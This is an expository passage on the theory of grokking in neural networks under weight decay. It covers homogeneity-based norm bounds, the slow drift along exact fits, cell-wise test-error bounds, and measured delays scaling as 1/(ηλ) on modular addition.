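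If every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without biases doubles, each hidden unit's output doubles, and the doubled output weights double it again, so every prediction quadruples. A network is homogeneous of degree H if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its predictions by c^H. The linear model has H = 1, and a ReLU network without biases has H equal to its number of layers. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, biases, normalisation layers and standard attention generally break the property. (A bias inside the hidden layer of a two-layer network does no harm, because it scales together with the weights beside it.)

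Differentiating f(cθ; x) = c^H f(θ; x) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity, θ·∇f = Hf, where ∇f is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights.

Now suppose that all labels are zero and that training follows gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, in which time t is η times the number of steps. The weights move with velocity −(1/n)Σf(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) − λθ. Taking the inner product with θ and applying Euler's identity gives

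½ d‖θ‖²/dt = −H × (mean squared training prediction) − λ‖θ‖²

The first term on the right is never positive, so

‖θ(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt) ‖θ(0)‖

Predictions shrink faster than the weights. Homogeneity means that f(θ; x) is ‖θ‖^H times the prediction of the rescaled weight vector θ/‖θ‖, which has length 1. If C(x) is the largest prediction that any weight vector of length 1 can make on x, then

|f(θ(t); x)| ≤ C(x) ‖θ(0)‖^H e^(−Hλt)

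For the two-layer ReLU network without biases, C(x) is at most half the length of x. The bound on the test error falls as e^(−2Hλt), with H = 2 for a two-layer network. At ηλ = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the weights halves every 69,000 steps, and the two-layer network's bound on the test error halves every 17,000 steps.

Gradient descent with finite steps obeys the corresponding bound, (1 − ηλ)^t ‖θ_0‖, if the steps are small enough. The norm expansion from the linear proof still works, with an extra factor of H on the inner-product term. The proof now requires ηS ≤ 2H(1 − ηλ), where S is the mean squared length of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ). In the two-layer ReLU network, S is at most ‖θ‖² times the mean squared length of the inputs. Since ‖θ‖ never grows, a learning rate that satisfies the condition at the first step, with this upper bound in place of S, also satisfies it at every later step. A large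 initial norm therefore requires a small learning rate, unlike in the linear model.

The two-weight model shows the faster decay if a product of two weights replaces each weight:

f = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

This model has H = 2. Starting from u₁ = v₁ = √3 and u₂ = v₂ = 2 gives the same initial coefficients as before, 3 and 4. The zero target, the single training example, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 are also unchanged. The training loss falls below 0.01 at step 30, compared with step 29 in the linear model. The test error falls below 0.01 at step 1,844, half the linear model's 3,688, because decay multiplies both u₂ and v₂ by 0.999 at each step, and so their product by 0.998.

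With other labels the bound can fail, as in the linear model, because fitting the data can lengthen the weights.

### The plateau has no proof

The linear theorem also needed a lower bound on the test error, and both steps in proving that bound fail for networks. In a linear model, only weight decay acts on the unseen part of the weights, so that part shrinks at a known rate. In a network, the data gradient can change almost any weight once the features have changed. The linear proof then used the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to convert the length of the unseen part into test error. This doesn't work for a homogeneous network, because large weights can produce tiny predictions. For example, two hidden units with identical input weights and opposite output weights cancel exactly, however large those weights are.

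Xu and colleagues review earlier proofs for networks and find that none covers every stage of grokking. Two are incomplete for the end of training. One guarantees only that training approaches a point satisfying the conditions for an optimum, which may not be the global one, and the other doesn't show that gradient descent reaches a small-norm solution that generalises. A third proof, for clustered data that a straight boundary can't separate, doesn't establish the plateau. It shows that the network overfits after a single step and eventually classifies new inputs perfectly, but it doesn't rule out that performance on new inputs starts improving at the second step.

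Xu and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, so for networks they rely on experiments. They trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on the zero target 50 times, each with a new dataset and new starting weights, and plotted the training and test losses beside those of ridge regression. In their experiments on nonlinear networks, the delay depended on the hyperparameters in qualitatively the same way as in the linear bounds. Because the target is zero, the eventual fall in test error already follows from the norm bound, so the informative part of these curves is how long the fall takes.

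### The slow drift along the exact fits

Boursier and colleagues describe the whole path of gradient flow for a general smooth loss as λ goes to zero, without using homogeneity.

When λ is small, the weights at first follow nearly the same path as they would without decay. After time T, the two paths differ by at most λTe^(cT) times the largest weight norm in the region, where c bounds the curvature of the loss there. For any fixed T this bound goes to zero as λ does, so the weights come close to the local minimum of the training loss that they would reach without decay. That minimum is an exact fit only if its training loss is zero. This first phase ends at a time of order ln(1/λ).

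On an exact fit the data gradient is zero, and only the decay, −λθ, moves the weights. If part of this pull points off the set of exact fits, the training error rises slightly and the data push back almost at once. The part that points along the set meets no resistance. In the rescaled time τ = λt, the motion is

dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ

where P(θ) projects onto the directions that stay within the set of exact fits. Among those directions, this is the one that lowers the norm fastest. The drift takes a time of order 1/λ because its speed is proportional to λ.

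In the linear model, the exact fits form a flat set that extends along the unseen directions, so P is the same everywhere on it. P projects θ onto its unseen part u, and the equation becomes du/dτ = −u. So u shrinks as e^(−τ) = e^(−λt), the continuous version of (1 − ηλ)^t, while the seen part stays at the minimum-norm interpolator. Boursier and colleagues solve this case exactly and recover both rates, h + λ in a seen direction and λ in an unseen one.

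In a network the set of exact fits is usually curved, and the norm need not fall exponentially to its final value. A simple example is the model f = uvx with a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. The exact fits form the curve uv = 1. The data gradient never changes u² − v², so weight decay alone shrinks this difference, in proportion to e^(−2λt). Starting from u = 4 and v = 0.25, with λ = 0.01, the weight norm falls from 4.01 to 1.72 by t = 100 and settles near 1.41, where u and v are equal.

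Throughout this drift, the model's prediction stays within 1% of x for every input x. The norm falls by almost two thirds but the predictions don't improve, so a theorem about the norm doesn't by itself imply a lower test error. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to Boursier and colleagues, who prove neither that the undecayed solution generalises badly nor that the decayed one generalises well.

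The drift also may not reach the exact fit with the smallest norm. It stops where no small move along the set of exact fits lowers the norm further, and that point may be only a local minimum of the norm.

### Three regression experiments

Boursier and colleagues test this account on three regression problems where they know the true function. Times in the table are the number of steps multiplied by η.

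| Model | True function | Data | Weights | λ | Data fitted by | Good solution by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion | A 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 | Half of the entries | 400 | 10⁻³ | about 1 | 10⁴ |
| Two-layer ReLU network | A sum of three ReLU units | 10 points | 300 | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁵ |
| Diagonal linear network | Three Fourier terms | 12 points | 122 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10⁵ |

In matrix completion, the model is the product of two 20 × 10 matrices, so it can represent matrices of rank up to 10. Its singular values quickly grow large as it fits the known entries. From about t = 100, all but three decay towards zero, and the remaining three approach those of the true matrix. The diagonal linear network multiplies each of 61 Fourier features by a product uv and ends with zero test loss.

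These models succeed because a penalty on squared weights treats a product differently from a single weight. As in the classifier whose useful coefficient was a product, the penalty on a coefficient uv is in effect proportional to its absolute value. Small weights in the diagonal network therefore mean a small ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, which favours sparse functions. For a product of two matrices, small weights mean a small sum of singular values, which favours low rank. In the ReLU network, small weights are thought to favour functions with few kinks. Each true function in the table is simple in the way its model favours. Twelve points would not determine a function with sixty sizeable Fourier coefficients, and nothing would make the drift end near it.

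The theorem does not fully cover the successful cases. Boursier and colleagues prove that the exact fits form a smooth set only where no weight in the diagonal network is zero, and only where the weight matrix in matrix completion is invertible. Sparse and low-rank solutions can lie exactly at the excluded points, so the theorem describes training as it approaches them but not once it reaches them. They leave this as an open problem. ReLU networks fall outside the theorem because their loss isn't smooth.

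### Bounding the test error cell by cell

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, aim at the test error itself. They study residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, trained on squared loss with weight decay. They divide the input space into cells, one around each training input. One choice is to assign every point to its nearest training input. If x lies in the cell of xᵢ, and g is the true function, then

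test error ≤ 3 × average of (f(x) − f(xᵢ))² + 3 × average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + 3 × average of (yᵢ − g(x))²

Weight decay acts on the first average, the prediction variation, which measures how much the model's output varies within a cell. The middle average measures how well the model fits its training labels, and the last depends only on the data.

Their bound splits the variation into one part per layer. Each part shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2Hηλ per step, apart from some remainder terms, where H is now the total degree with which the weights up to that layer enter its contribution. This is the same e^(−2Hλt) decay as in the homogeneous bound, and the guaranteed rate is faster for later layers because H is larger for them. The networks need only be approximately homogeneous, and their departure from homogeneity is one of the remainders. The others are proportional to the penalised loss at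 the start of the period and to the largest data gradient during it, divided by λ.

Late improvement therefore occurs if the remainders are smaller than the target level of variation and training stays near the exact fits for a number of steps of order 1/(Hηλ), times a logarithm. On this account, grokking is the case where the model fits the labels long before the variation has had time to decay.

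The condition is hard to meet. Near the exact fits, the data gradient is at most of order η, so its remainder is of order η/λ, and the learning rate has to be far smaller than λ to keep it small. At the end of training the data gradient equals −λθ, so the remainder is proportional to the norm of the final weights and vanishes only if those weights are zero.

To guarantee that training reaches an exact fit, Wang and colleagues also assume that the exact fits separate the starting weights from a small region around the origin. In the two-weight model, the exact fits form a line that does this in the plane. With two or more training labels, the assumption will normally fail, because the exact fits generally have at least two fewer dimensions than the weight space and so can't divide it, just as a line can't divide three-dimensional space. In the diagonal network with 12 examples, the exact fits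 have 110 dimensions and the weight space has 122.

Even when it holds, the bound can't guarantee very low test error. If each cell contains the points nearest to its training input, the data term is three times the test error of a predictor that copies the label of the nearest training example. In the Gaussian experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 features, that predictor's test error would be nearly twice that of predicting zero everywhere. Because every term is an upper bound, the bound also can't show that the test error is high before it falls. Wang and colleagues present the connection to grokking as qualitative, a baseline that others could sharpen for particular tasks.

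### Measured delays on modular addition

Truong and colleagues measured how the delay depends on λ in a one-layer transformer trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW at η = 0.001. They counted the data as fitted at 99% training accuracy and the model as generalising at 99% accuracy on held-out examples. The table covers the four values of λ at which all ten networks generalised. The third column is the paper's norm-adjusted delay multiplied by the norm ratio to undo the adjustment.

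| λ | Steps until generalisation | Delay after fitting | λ × delay | Squared norm at fitting | Squared norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | about 12,100 | 1,210 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | about 4,200 | 1,260 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | about 2,150 | 1,070 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1 | 2,100 | about 990 | 990 | 2,648 | 266 |

The delay is close to proportional to 1/λ. Truong and colleagues describe the scaling as only approximate, because the total time rises sixfold rather than tenfold as λ falls from 1 to 0.1. But the total includes the time to fit the data, which doesn't grow as λ shrinks. They correct for this by dividing by the logarithm of the norm ratio, but the corrected figures vary more (from 434 to 625) than λ times the delay does.

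Truong and colleagues attribute the failures at λ = 0.01 and below to weight decay being too weak to open a gap between the two norms. But those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, and if the 1/λ pattern continues, λ = 0.01 would need about 120,000 steps.

Their evidence for the dependence on the learning rate η is weaker. With λ = 1, halving η from 0.002 to 0.001 roughly doubled the time to generalise, from 840 to 1,760 steps. At η = 0.0001 it took about 100,000 steps, about six times as many as the 1/η law predicts from the first two runs. They report an R² of 0.92 for a straight-line fit against 1/η, but that line has a large negative intercept, so the fit does not show that the time is proportional to 1/η.

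Truong and colleagues' law predicts the delay between fitting and generalisation by multiplying 1/(ηλ) by the logarithm of the ratio of the squared norms at fitting and after generalisation. Across seven moduli, the predicted and measured delays have a correlation of 0.91. But the norm ratio accounts for only a small part of the difference in delay between modular multiplication and addition. Modulo 97, the logarithm is 3.2 for multiplication and 2.6 for addition, while the delay is 3,320 steps for multiplication and 950 for addition, a 3.5-fold difference. With the fitted shrinkage rates, the law gives about 2,050 steps for multiplication, which is too short, and 1,320 for addition, which is too long.

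Kim also tested the delay on modular addition, using the formula for momentum, in which the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). On a log-log plot, the measured delays had a slope of 1.01, compared with 1 for exact proportionality. The late decay of the test error also closely matched the predicted rate.

The theory behind that prediction treats the network as linear near one reference point and computes the unseen directions there once. Kim writes that feature learning, which can create new directions that matter for prediction, quantitatively affected the results of this benchmark. The delay still followed the formula closely, even though the formula assumes fixed features and the network's features changed.

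### Two mechanisms with the same clock

Feature learning can also produce a slope of 1, so that slope is less informative than it looks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* shows how this happens using the network's tangent kernel, a matrix whose entries are the inner products of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) and ∇f(xⱼ). The kernel describes which changes in the training predictions small weight changes can easily produce. In a linear model it is ΦΦᵀ, which stays fixed during training.

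Suppose first that a homogeneous network has a fixed kernel. Along an eigenvector of the kernel, let h be the eigenvalue divided by n. Training then stops short of the label by a fraction

Hλ/(h + Hλ)

This is the ridge shortfall λ/(h + λ) with Hλ in place of λ. The shortfall is largest in directions that the current features represent poorly.

In a real network this leftover error keeps changing the kernel. For a two-layer network, the paper follows a single direction of the target, along which the kernel has strength Λ and the target has size y. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the strength grows approximately as

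dΛ/dt = 2λ(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

where a measures how strongly the remaining error strengthens the features. The paper assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. The first term in the bracket comes from the leftover error, which is itself proportional to λ, and the second from the shrinking of the weights. So both the growth and the shrinkage happen on a time scale of 1/λ. With ay = 1 and a very small λ, for example, growing from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 0.41/λ.

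The delay in ridge regression is the time an error in the unseen weights takes to shrink, while here it is the time a useful feature takes to grow. Both take about 1/(ηλ) steps, so, as the paper notes, timing of this form can't be used to distinguish feature learning from fixed features. The measurements by Truong and colleagues and by Kim have the same limitation.

Tracking the features during the plateau can distinguish the two explanations. The paper trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 and computed its kernel during training. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, training accuracy was near its maximum for much of the time, but the kernel developed a stronger periodic pattern across the answers, matching the periodic structure of modular addition. The kernel of a model with fixed features can't change in this way. The evidence comes from one small network and shows that the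 features changed during the delay, but it doesn't quite prove that the change caused the late improvement.

The same paper also includes broader timing experiments. The step at which held-out accuracy reached 10% scaled as 1/(ηλ) in a grid of networks trained on addition modulo 23. The step at which it reached 80% scaled the same way in a grid of small transformers, which are not homogeneous. The theoretical curves that separate memorising from generalising runs have constants fitted to the observed boundaries, so comparing them with the data tests the shape of the boundary but not how much the kernel grew.

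### Which norm, if any

The 1/(ηλ) timescale also applies to penalties other than the sum of squared weights. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues' work on penalties beyond the Euclidean norm (2025) covers a general loss with a general penalty. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, training first minimises the loss, and the penalty then drives a phase lasting about 1/(ηλ) steps. The choice of penalty affects which exact fit this second phase favours. This matches the diagonal network above, where the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients singles out the true function, although the optimiser only shrinks squared weights.

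A network can also generalise well while its Euclidean norm rises. Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer network on sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether the sum of three hidden input bits is odd. In all 15 runs, the network generalised as soon as it fitted the training data or slightly before, and its squared norm ended 1.6 to 2 times as large as when it fitted the data. They count this as support for their theorem that, under regularised training, a delay requires the norm to fall, and the result does fit the theorem, since there was no delay. The norm did rise during a delay in the two-layer network that learned a quadratic function without any decay, but the theorem doesn't apply there because it assumes a positive λ.

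The three networks that generalised at λ = 2, after about 44,000 steps, are harder to reconcile with the explanation that delayed generalisation comes from a falling norm. The mean squared norm at that strength was 599 when the networks fitted the data and 602 afterwards. Unless fitting took most of those 44,000 steps, these networks went through a long delay without any fall in the norm.
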